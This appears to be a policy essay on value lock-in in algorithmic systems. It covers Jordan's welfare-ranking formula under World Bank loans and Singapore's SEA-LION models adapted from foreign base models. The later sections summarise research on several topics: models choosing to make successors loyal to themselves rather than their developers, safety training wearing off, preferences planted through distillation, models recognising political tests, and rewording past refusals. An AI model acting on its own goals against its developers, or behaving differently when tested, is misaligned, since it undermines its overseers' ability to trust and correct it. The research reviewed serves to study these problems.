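Critics could see the multiplier because it was a single number in a published equation, and anyone with a calculator could work out how it changed a patient's estimated kidney function. But if a benefits chatbot built on a language model tends to send people to a lawyer instead of explaining how to appeal, that tendency is spread across billions of numerical settings, none of which stands for appeals. Only the parts around the model, such as a system prompt or a fraud threshold, are as easy to inspect as the multiplier was.

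The kidney equation was also easier to replace than a language model. The 2021 version used the same blood test and changed one part of a doctor's routine. An agency can usually find another language model, but the new model will differ from the old one in many ways, most of them unrequested. Kidney researchers could also test both equations against measured GFR, a standard that both Williams and his opponents accept, but there is no comparable test of how firmly a chatbot should encourage an appeal.

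The power to set rules for every user depends more on institutions than on technology. The transplant network had that power and finished the change in 18 months, while clinics elsewhere were still working through it in 2026. A government can have the same power over its own agencies, but it does not automatically have power over the company that trains the model.

Finally, the transplant programmes could put a patient's old creatinine results through the corrected formula to find the date on which the patient should have qualified. An office that keeps its claims data could rescore old fraud cases similarly. Stored chatbot conversations are less useful. The office could put a claimant's old question to a corrected model and get a better answer, but it still wouldn't know whether that answer would have led her to appeal.

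## Poverty-scoring formulas spread by development lenders

The formulas that many poorer countries use to choose which families get cash assistance often arrived with loans and foreign advisers, whereas anyone could copy the kidney multiplier from a journal. Most are versions of the proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things an official can see or look up, such as its size, its roof and whether it owns a car. The World Bank, the largest lender for social protection, has financed many of them.

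### From a survey to a list of recipients

Where most people have payslips, a benefits office can check a claimant's income. Where most work is informal, it has to look for signs of income instead. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) describe the usual solution, a score that the government gives each household for a fairly small set of easily observed characteristics. It takes four steps:

1. Interviewers survey a sample of households, perhaps 10,000, and record what each one consumes along with its visible traits.
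2. Statisticians run a regression, which finds the weight for each trait that best predicts consumption across the sample.
3. Officials collect only the traits from everyone who applies, and the formula turns them into a score.
4. The programme pays the households that score below a cut-off.

The regression usually predicts the logarithm of consumption, so each trait multiplies the estimate, as race did in the kidney equation. The table applies invented weights to two families in one village. The score is estimated monthly consumption per person, and the poverty line and the cut-off are both $60.

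| Trait | Weight | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Six or more people | × 0.70 | 84 | 84 |
| Tin walls | × 0.80 | 67 | 67 |
| Head of household did not finish primary school | × 0.85 | 57 | 57 |
| Owns a car | × 1.40 | 80 | No car, so still 57 |
| **Decision** | | **Refused** | **Paid** |
| What the family really consumes | | 50 | 75 |

The first family's car is a 25-year-old pickup that it uses to fetch water. The second family has a son abroad who sends money, which the formula cannot capture. The weight for cars may be accurate on average, because car owners in the survey consumed 40 per cent more than similar households without cars, but most of those owners had better cars than the first family's pickup.

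Statisticians could add the car's age to the formula, but some error would remain, and it tends to hurt the same people. A regression line passes through the averages in the data, so it tends to overestimate living standards for the poorest households and underestimate them for the richest, as VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes* explains. A family ruined by illness or debt gets the same score as an ordinary family with the same kind of roof.

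The survey can also be wrong because households misreport their consumption. *A very poor means test?* finds that misreporting increased targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent when the poverty line was $1.25 a day. When the programme instead aimed at the poorest 30 per cent, misreporting made little difference because it hardly changed how households ranked.

### What the regression leaves to the government

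After scoring applicants, governments must still decide who should be paid. Many rank applicants by score and pay from the bottom up until a fixed budget runs out, so a family can lose its payment because its neighbours got poorer. An entitlement instead pays everyone who meets the rule, and spending rises when more people become poor.

Setting the cut-off, like setting the fraud threshold in the benefits office, means trading one kind of error for another. Refusing a poor household is an exclusion error, and paying one that is not poor is an inclusion error. Raising the cut-off in the example from 60 to 81 would bring in the family with the pickup, but also every better-off household that scores between those figures.

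The designers also chose the household as the unit, so the formula treats everyone under one roof as equally poor. The payment usually goes to one member, and a woman whose husband keeps the money has the same score as he does. Brown and colleagues warn that household data may be a poor guide to how individuals live.

### From Chile to the World Bank's borrowers

Chile's military government introduced a scoring form, the Ficha CAS, in 1980. Municipal staff recorded families' housing conditions, schooling and work, and the form sorted them by need so that a small social budget would go to the poorest. Colombia built a national scoring system called SISBEN in the mid-1990s, and Mexico began scoring rural households for its Progresa cash programme in 1997. Each country set its own weights, but all three ranked households by visible traits.

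The World Bank made the method easier to adopt. In 1980 it began the Living Standards Measurement Study, a programme of household surveys that record both consumption and living conditions, the data needed to fit the regression. In 1995 two of its economists, Margaret Grosh and Judy Baker, used such surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru to simulate how well proxy formulas would work.

The Bank also supported targeting without this formula. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University notes that the Bank has backed Brazil's Bolsa Família since 2003. That programme selected poor families by the income they declared.

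By the 2010s the Bank was also financing social registries, databases that hold applicants' details for several programmes. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that the number of countries with a registry rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. In the Middle East and North Africa, eight of the Bank's ten borrowers had taken loans to introduce or upgrade registries and related targeting systems. Morocco's project dates from 2017 and Egypt's from the end of 2022.

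Several things carried the method from one government to the next, and they fit the channels of policy diffusion described earlier:

| What carried it | Channel | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Loan conditions | Coercion | The lender released money when the government applied or improved the formula |
| Consultants and lenders' staff | Learning | Advisers brought methods and results from earlier countries |
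| Ready-made surveys | Learning | A country that had run the survey already had the data for a formula |
| Shared registries | Competition, in the sense of compatibility | A programme with its own criteria had to do without data and systems that others shared |
| Prizes and praise for model countries | Imitation | Other ministries saw an example that looked modern and successful |

The same people often work on targeting in several countries. Matthew Wai-Poi co-wrote an Indonesian trial of targeting methods and, later, the study behind the World Bank's estimates of how far Jordan's programme reduces poverty. Expertise normally spreads this way, and a country with few statisticians benefits from it, but the advisers know most about the method they have worked on.

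How much the World Bank pressured governments to adopt the formula is disputed. Nicholas Freeland, a social protection consultant and harsh critic of the formula, writes of countries that the Bank "persuaded to sign up" to it. But governments also had their own reasons. A formula gives ministers an answer to accusations of favoritism, and the World Bank's 2022 review of targeting, quoted by Human Rights Watch, observed that finance and planning ministries often see the proxy means test as scientific and as a protection against patronage.

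### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan launched Takaful, a monthly cash programme, in May 2019. Two World Bank loans worth $2 billion supported wider economic reforms, which removed fuel subsidies and raised the sales tax. The loans included $200 million for social assistance to soften the effect of higher prices.

The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first checks whether a household is eligible. The head must be a Jordanian citizen, for example, and the household must fall below the official poverty line. The fund then ranks the eligible households with a formula that uses 57 indicators. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The others received a message saying they were "not among the poorest".

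Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, among them 36 individuals or families who had applied to Takaful, and obtained explanations from the fund. It learned how some of the indicators work:

- A car less than five years old disqualifies a household. An older one only lowers its chances, and about a quarter of recipients own cars.
- A business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more also disqualifies its owner.
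- The formula assumes that each animal a family owns brings in a certain income.
- Higher electricity and water use makes a household look better off.
- If an applicant reports an income higher than the formula's estimate, the higher figure counts.

Some of these assumptions can be badly wrong. A Jordanian study found that almost three quarters of the low- and middle-income households surveyed in Amman lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Mariam, a villager in the south whose family lost its payments in 2022, said, "The car destroyed us." The family used the car to fetch water and sometimes couldn't afford diesel. She could not be sure the car was the reason, because the fund does not publish its indicators and weights. In the same village, a community activist had six or seven neighbours' cars registered in his name to help them qualify.

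The application form distorted the data as well. Applicants said it rejected applications if expenses exceeded income. The fund replied that it allowed a gap of about 20 per cent and had set the limit because many people were declaring high expenses and no income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised their income figure or lowered their expenses to get their applications accepted. Since reported income replaces the formula's estimate when it is higher, a family that inflated its income may have hurt its ranking.

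These interviews show how the formula can go wrong, but not how often, because the 36 applicants were not a random sample. The interviews also don't distinguish the effects of bad scoring from those of a small budget. The government found about 580,000 households below the poverty line in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023). A World Bank fact sheet says the fund, including its older programmes, supported 220,000 households a month in 2023. Even if every payment had gone to a household below the line, about 360,000 would have received nothing.

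#### Who could change what

One of Takaful's most contested rules, which has little to do with prediction, is that the formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household. A Jordanian woman normally cannot pass her citizenship to her children if their father is a foreigner, so the formula treats most mothers in this position as living alone, however many children they have. If a mother does qualify, she gets the minimum payment of 40 dinars.

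The government could have corrected this. In 2020 it admitted these families to an emergency version of the programme that ran on the same platform, but it excluded them again from the next round that December. The exclusion was the government's own value choice, and neither the formula nor the lender had locked it in. The fund also stopped using the ranking to set payment amounts after recipients complained that they were arbitrary and confusing.

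Ranking itself was harder to reverse, because loan money depended on extending it. The World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Second Additional Financing* (2022) lists the steps that would release each payment. These are some of them:

| What Jordan had to do | Money that depended on it |
|---|---|
| Revise the formula after an evaluation and have the fund's board approve it | $10 million |
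| Put the revised formula into use | $50 million |
| Stop admitting new households to the older monthly programme | $11.3 million |
| Move that programme's recipients to Takaful if they qualify under the formula | $75 million |

So Jordan earned money both for correcting the formula and for closing the main alternative to it. The board stopped new enrolment in the older programme on the last day of 2020. The Bank expected only 40 to 50 per cent of the older programme's recipients to qualify for Takaful, and planned to phase out the older programme for the rest over several years.

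The older programmes had made a different value choice by supporting female-headed households regardless of how poor they were. According to the World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project*, such households made up 61 per cent of their recipients but only 4 per cent of Takaful's, partly because the older programmes already covered many of the poor ones. The Bank had a reasonable case for the change, since female-headed households had a lower poverty rate than others (12.4 per cent against 16.1) and it calculated that allocating those programmes' places by formula would cut poverty by another 0.4 percentage points at no extra cost. But a widow just above the cut-off would lose support she had received because she was a widow, even if the formula measured her poverty accurately.

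The 2020 loan also required that any change to the eligibility criteria for emergency payments follow methods "satisfactory to the Bank". A lender has good reason to insist on this, since a government might otherwise steer the money to its supporters. But a government with different priorities then has to persuade its lender as well as its own ministers.

None of this proves that Jordan experienced value lock-in. Its government had used poverty targeting since 2004, requested the extra loan and, according to the Bank's fact sheet, developed the formula itself. Nothing suggests that it wanted to stop ranking households and couldn't. The conditions still made it more expensive to stop if the government ever wanted to.

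#### The World Bank's reply

The Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. The Bank estimated that the programme had cut the poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points. It said 99.7 per cent of the $1.01 billion emergency project, which also paid wage subsidies, went directly to beneficiaries. The registry and payment system also let Jordan pay 237,000 households quickly at the start of the pandemic.

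The Bank and Human Rights Watch give conflicting accounts of whether applicants can find out why they were refused. According to the Bank's fact sheet, applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. Human Rights Watch met people who had no idea why the fund had refused them, including one woman who appealed and was refused again without explanation. The fact sheet is undated but includes figures for 2023, so access may have improved after some of the interviews. The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees assigned to the whole programme.

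The fund has one good argument for keeping the weights secret, which is that publishing them makes the formula easier to cheat as well as easier to challenge. In Colombia, the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that SISBEN scores began to bunch just below the eligibility limit at about the time local officials learned how the formula worked. A government that keeps the weights secret could still publish error rates and let outside researchers test the formula under a confidentiality agreement.

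Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace Takaful with benefits for everyone in a category, such as all children or all older people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, rising to slightly above 2 per cent of national income by 2035. The first-year cost is close to the 240 million dinars budgeted for the fund's cash programme in 2023, but the money would be spread over many more people.

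### How accurate the formulas are

In the best-known test of the method outside Jordan, *A Poor Means Test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) applied several versions of the formula to survey data from nine African countries and compared each household's score with its actual consumption. The results were fairly discouraging. In most cases the formula at least halved the rate of inclusion errors, but it did so by leaving out many poor households.

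They then gave each simulated programme a budget large enough to end poverty if it could identify poor households perfectly. None of the methods brought the poverty rate below about three quarters of its starting level. Formulas designed to predict well for poor households, instead of for the average one, usually did better. Yet a basic income paid to everyone, or a simple scorecard of household members, reduced poverty as much or almost as much. The study first appeared in 2016 in the World Bank's working paper series, so the Bank's advisers had access to this evidence before Takaful began.

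The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a real programme. Officials make mistakes, people hide their cars, and even with a basic income, officials have to find everyone. Jordan's formula uses administrative records that most of the nine countries would not have had, so its error rate could be quite different.

In an experiment with real payments in 640 Indonesian villages, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared three ways of choosing recipients: a proxy means test, a meeting at which villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest, and a combination of the two. The proxy means test was somewhat better than the villagers at identifying people who consumed less than $2 a day, but the difference was too small to change a typical programme's effect on poverty.

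Local elites had not captured the meetings. Villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty. Their lists agreed more closely with how people ranked one another and themselves than with measured consumption, as Alatas and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper. Villagers were also more satisfied with the results. They made more errors than the formula if poverty is defined by consumption, but fewer if it is defined by local judgement. The regression can't settle which definition is right, because someone chose consumption as its target before running it.

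In a later Indonesian trial covering 600 villages, people had to come and apply. Alatas and colleagues found that this self-selection reached poorer people than the proxy means test and cost less to administer.

### The case for scoring anyway

Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken, two of the economists who did the Indonesian work, defended targeting in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018). They used data from Indonesia and Peru to show that even an error-prone formula can do more good than an equal payment to everyone, because each recipient gets far more from the same budget.

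Suppose a country has a million households, 200,000 of them poor, and $100 million to spend. A universal payment gives every household $100, so the poor receive $20 million in all. Now suppose the country instead uses a formula to select 200,000 households, and half of those selected are not poor. Each selected household gets $500, so the poor receive $50 million, but 100,000 poor households get nothing.

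Hanna and Olken accept that this treats equally poor families unequally, and that universal payments are simpler. When a government picks one scheme over the other, it makes a value choice about how much weight that unfairness deserves. The argument also assumes a fixed budget. The International Labour Organization and other critics reply that governments can raise more revenue or move money from elsewhere. If a universal benefit attracted enough extra money, the comparison would favor it, but a government in debt can't count on that.

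The World Bank's 2022 review, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, is more cautious than the Bank's critics sometimes suggest. It treats the choice of method as a matter of values and local conditions as well as evidence, discusses the formula's built-in errors, and focuses largely on improving data and administration. That is sensible advice for a government that has already decided to target its payments. Jordan's loan conditions were less open to other methods, since they rewarded improving the ranking and closing a programme that did not use one.

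### New predictions and older priorities

Chile, where the scoring form began, has since replaced it twice. A form introduced in 2007 tried to measure a household's capacity to earn, and families had an incentive to understate what they had. The Social Registry of Households replaced that form in 2016. It relies much more on tax, pension and other official records, and less on what a visitor sees in the home. The main change was in the evidence used, as the registry still sorts households into bands, starting with the poorest 40 per cent.

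Chile changed its priorities in 2022 by introducing a pension for everyone aged 65 or over except the richest tenth. The state now has to identify a well-off minority, so mistakes are much less likely to leave a poor person with nothing. This change required a decision to pay more people and the money to do it, but not a better poverty formula.

Togo changed the prediction method the most. It had no social registry during the pandemic, so researchers used satellite images to find the poorest areas and a machine-learning model to estimate people's poverty from their mobile phone records. The Novissi cash programme then paid the people whom the model placed below a cut-off. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) found that the phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than choosing recipients by area, but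 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that would have needed a full registry.

Novissi used new data but kept the cut-off and the aim of finding the poorest. The researchers could not measure consumption in a short telephone interview, so they trained the model to predict a proxy means score. Novissi did change one older value choice by paying individuals rather than heads of households. It also introduced a new form of exclusion, because people without phones had no records to score.

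In Jordan the ranking is spreading to other services. The World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025) provides $400 million and aims for a registry covering 75 per cent of the population. An upgraded welfare formula is to select 150,000 people for health insurance. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* (2025) again links payments to better targeting and a larger registry, but warns that an inaccurate or opaque formula could make benefits unequal. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Bank had paid out $111 million and the government had postponed the new registry's launch from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

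The dedicated payments promised to 20,000 older and disabled people may depart from the programme's use of ranking. The Bank's assessment describes a new cash programme for individuals with several kinds of vulnerability. If age or disability is enough to qualify, that would be a small value correction. If applicants also have to pass the welfare formula, the correction is mostly a change of unit from households to individuals.

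The ranking becomes harder to abandon as more programmes use the registry. The number of institutions connected to Jordan's registry rose from 15 in June 2020 to 37 two years later, according to a World Bank progress report, before falling to 31. Takaful's database had already helped to deliver electricity support, transport subsidies and compensation for higher bread prices. Each new use spreads the cost of maintaining the data across more programmes, an example of increasing returns. A ministry that drops the score also has to find another way to select people for every benefit that relies on it.

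The data are less of an obstacle to replacing the ranking. Human Rights Watch, which wants the ranking abolished, recommends keeping Jordan's registry and adapting it for universal benefits. The government could use the birth dates in such a database to pay a benefit for every child. It would spend less on household surveys and home visits, but it would have to renegotiate its loan conditions and fund benefits for everyone the formula now excludes.

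## National language models built on a foreign base model

A government that wants a language model for its own languages can train one from scratch or adapt a base model, which is a general model that another organisation has already trained. Adapting is far cheaper, but the base model carries its maker's value choices, and unlike the kidney multiplier, those choices don't appear in a published equation. Singapore has tried both approaches.

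### The changing base of SEA-LION

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) comes from AI Singapore, a national network of research institutions. The state's National Research Foundation pays for it. The project started in 2023 as a response to the English bias of mainstream models, according to Computer Weekly.

| Version | Year | Base model | Maker of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2023 | None, trained from scratch | AI Singapore |
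| v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta, United States |
| v3 and v3.5 | 2024–25 | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Google and Meta, United States |
| v4 | From 2025 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus | Google; Alibaba, China; Swiss public institutions |
| v4.5 (27-billion-parameter model) | 2026 | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba |

Singapore added a Chinese supplier without committing to it exclusively. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the first Qwen version as a replacement, which is only partly right. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a version of v4 built on Gemma 3 the same year, and the collection page for AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* lists models on all three bases.

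AI Singapore's reasons for choosing Qwen were mostly practical. Qwen had been trained on 36 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) covering 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba's engineers helped with the work, and Alibaba Cloud advertised better multilingual accuracy in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). The resulting model ranked first on AI Singapore's own leaderboard among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). An earlier team had picked Gemma 2 for similar reasons, its vocabulary and its performance for its size, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

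AI Singapore's tests cover translation, summarising, reasoning, toxicity and cultural knowledge, among other things. None of the tests it lists for v4.5 measures political leaning, so two base models with opposite leanings could get the same scores.

#### What a change of base costs

For the first Qwen version, AI Singapore continued the model's pretraining (the first, general stage of training) on English and regional text. It then post-trained the model on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. It kept Qwen's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. TechNode puts the regional text at 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of what Alibaba had already used to train the model. Alibaba had also post-trained the model before AI Singapore received it.

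A rough calculation shows why this is affordable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 100 billion tokens and 32 billion parameters need

6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

One of Nvidia's H100 processors, working at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need about 13,500 hours. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $40,000, excluding staff, data, failed runs and the question-and-answer stage. Training on Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens would have taken 360 times as much computing.

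Singapore's expensive assets are its regional texts, question sets and tests, which work with any base model. That probably explains how one team can support three bases. A change of base means more work for an agency that has tuned SEA-LION on its own case files, because it has to tune and test again. But the agency can refuse the change because it holds its own copy of the model. Alibaba can't alter that copy, whereas the owner of a rented chatbot can change the chatbot overnight.

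Supplier lock-in is therefore weak here, but each new base model brings a new set of values that somebody has to discover. A national developer may do little of this work. For the 2026 version, post-training consisted only of merging and distillation, which trained the model to imitate a much larger Qwen model. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to whoever uses it. If a ministry skips that training, the model's refusal behavior will come mostly from Alibaba.

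### Switzerland's Apertus

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it from scratch, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, the training code, checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data. They also wrote a charter of values to guide post-training on contested questions.

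Because Apertus's training data is open, an outside researcher who finds a slanted answer about pensions can search the data for the cause. A well-funded team could then remove that material and retrain from an earlier snapshot of the model. Researchers can't do the same with Qwen, because Alibaba has released the model but not its training data.

Openness does not make a model neutral, because public web text has its own slants. It has also attracted few users in Southeast Asia so far. AI Singapore's collection page showed 296 downloads for the Apertus version, compared with about 1,300 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version and 2,900 for a Qwen version of the same size as the Apertus one. Apertus was less capable than the best open models of its year, and most developers choose models for their capability.

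### How far models differ by maker and language

Researchers began by comparing models' opinions with people's. In 2023 a team at Anthropic found that a model's default answers to international survey questions most resembled those of respondents in the United States and parts of Europe and South America. Since 2025 researchers have focused mostly on Chinese models, because Chinese developers must follow state rules on political content.

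The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. They repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, iHLS reported. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 per cent when they were in English.

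CAISI has a stake in the results, because it does this work under a presidential plan to keep American AI ahead. The commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's coverage has also been patchy. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported only on capability and cost.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a broader test from the model evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to 25 models in five languages and scored the answers from −1 to +1. DeepSeek R1 leaned furthest towards China's official positions, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. But the maker's country didn't fully predict a model's score. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less towards those positions than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and some Chinese models said bluntly that China violates human rights.

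Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger in Chinese models. Ozerov cites a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues with a similar result for other countries with little press freedom. State media probably supply much of the text in the languages of such countries.

This could matter in Singapore, where Mandarin is an official language. AI Singapore's model card for SEA-LION v4.5 lists seven regional languages used in fine-tuning, not including Chinese. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed the model's behavior least for residents who write to it in Mandarin. None of these evaluations included SEA-LION, so this is a guess, but AI Singapore could check it within a week.

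Counting refusals would not be enough, because Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position instead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models often deflected in Chinese, either by sending users to official channels or by hedging their help heavily. Someone who asks how to organise a petition and receives the address of the complaints office may be very satisfied with the service, even though the model did not answer the question.

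*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that Chinese models align more closely with the party at each release. This is hard to reconcile with Ozerov's ranking, in which DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, has the strongest lean. The two may also define alignment differently. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning if, among other things, it describes China's government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view. A ministry in Jakarta or Hanoi would want to test models with its own questions, including some about the South China Sea.

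### Which stage of training sets the values

How easily a national developer could change these leanings depends partly on when in training they form. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training usually follows, first with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers, and then with preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two answers.

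The clearest evidence on post-training comes from *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They started with four small Llama and Qwen base models and asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The table gives the results on immigration for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

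| Example answers used in fine-tuning | Stance of the examples, all topics | Change in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations with GPT-3.5 | 72% neutral | Neutral up 38 points |
| Alpaca, machine-written instructions and answers | 67% supporting | Supporting up 15 points, neutral up 1 |

The same base model ended up with different politics depending on which of two datasets it was trained on. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody had chosen them for their politics. Most of the change happened quickly, and the move to neutrality was complete after 9 per cent of the training.

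Preference training with two standard datasets did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised supporting answers on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the weak effect to the data, in which the better and worse answers differ mainly in style. So they wrote 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. One common method then raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the preferred answers opposed immigration. Another method, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly moved it.

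A ministry that wants to influence a model's stances should therefore take the most care with the example answers. It can't read 8 million of them, but it can sample them by topic. The study did not vary pretraining, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributes to those stances.

#### Values from pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For some models, this included extra synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor system loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action.

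| Extra documents | After pretraining | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | Between 9% and 34% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 9% |

The second column comes from tests with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Good behaviour learned in pretraining survived, and ordinary post-training did not reduce bad behaviour in the other models to the same level. The harm from documents about misbehaving AI did not last in this set-up, and models trained on them ended up behaving better than those with no extra documents. The harm did persist when the researchers added these documents late in training instead.

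The timing result is encouraging for a country that adapts a foreign model. When good documents were added only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, the rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout. Singapore's regional training used a hundred times as many tokens. However, the experiment measured the choices small English-language models made about AI safety, and attitudes to a government or a religion could behave differently. The web also contains far more text about China than a billion tokens could offset.

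#### Reversion

A correction can also wear off. In one of two tests of this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning. They then compared training an earlier snapshot to answer like a later one with training the later one to answer like the earlier. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, meaning it left the model with less error. Some of the gaps were tiny (such as 0.1719 against 0.1721) and others substantial (such as 0.1666 against 0.2346).

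In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest at first but became unsafe fastest, before levelling off near their original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The researchers compare it to a system of springs, and argue that the larger dataset acts like the stiffer spring.

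A model that nobody retrains stays as it is. The comparison suggests that a model reverts by itself, but in the experiment the researchers retrained theirs on data chosen to reverse the earlier training. A ministry would rarely do that, though it might fine-tune a corrected model again to handle a new tax form. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless data weakened safety training, so each later round of training is a reason to repeat the political tests.

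### Traits that travel in generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which gives values another way to spread. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers, and models trained on its conversations in the WildChat dataset became neutral too, whoever had made them. Values may also spread between countries this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) contends that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, so a Chinese model such as Qwen could have picked up some tendencies of American models.

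Anyone who reads WildChat can see the neutrality. Subliminal learning is stranger, because the trait passes through data that don't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

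Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and also when the add-on was too small or too large. It depended on the system prompt too. With one add-on size, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher gave these results:

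| System prompt when asked for a favourite animal | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| The one used in training, naming Qwen | 50.4% |
| One naming ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| None | 12.9% |
| Before training, for comparison | 8.9% |

Political values transferred accidentally through unrelated text therefore seem unlikely to survive several rounds of full training. Deliberate transfer is harder to rule out. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted preferences by training a student model to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token in number sequences. Those probabilities carry much more information than the finished text.

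SEA-LION v4.5 was trained in a similar way, to match the output probabilities of the larger Qwen model. Nothing suggests that anyone hid a preference in this process. The training used ordinary questions in regional languages, so the smaller model would pick up the larger model's way of answering them directly, without any subliminal effect.

### Changing the answers or the disposition

Shifting a model's answers can take almost no effort. Ozerov told models in a system prompt that they worked for a company in the United States, and their lean towards China generally fell. For some models, it was higher when the prompt named mainland China instead. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents also usually lowered it.

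Adding a sentence to the prompt changes what the model says under one set of conditions. It doesn't change the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to answer across all conditions, tested or not, and the old answers return when somebody deletes the sentence. The change is still good enough for many purposes. For example, an office that controls its own prompt and runs the same chatbot every day has no pressing need to know how the model would answer elsewhere.

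Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but it may change less than a test suggests. Some developers have fine-tuned Qwen models to remove the lean, and Ozerov found that it had fallen but "can still creep out". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* offers a parallel in how models refuse requests. Chinese models answered the great majority of the requests they had first refused in English once these were reworded, so they had kept the ability to help. The strictest models were not the hardest to get answers from this way.

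There is also evidence of deeper change. Tice and colleagues held out 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices on these questions from 40 to 6 per cent. Training on documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate on the matching questions but left it at 40 per cent on the held-out ones. A developer who tested only the matching questions would have seen an effect in both cases and could not have known which one extended to other questions.

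The wolf experiment shows the opposite risk, since an inspector who tested that model without a system prompt would have found almost nothing. The form of a question also affects the results. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. A multiple-choice test of political neutrality may therefore partly measure how well a model recognises such tests.

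### What a ministry could correct

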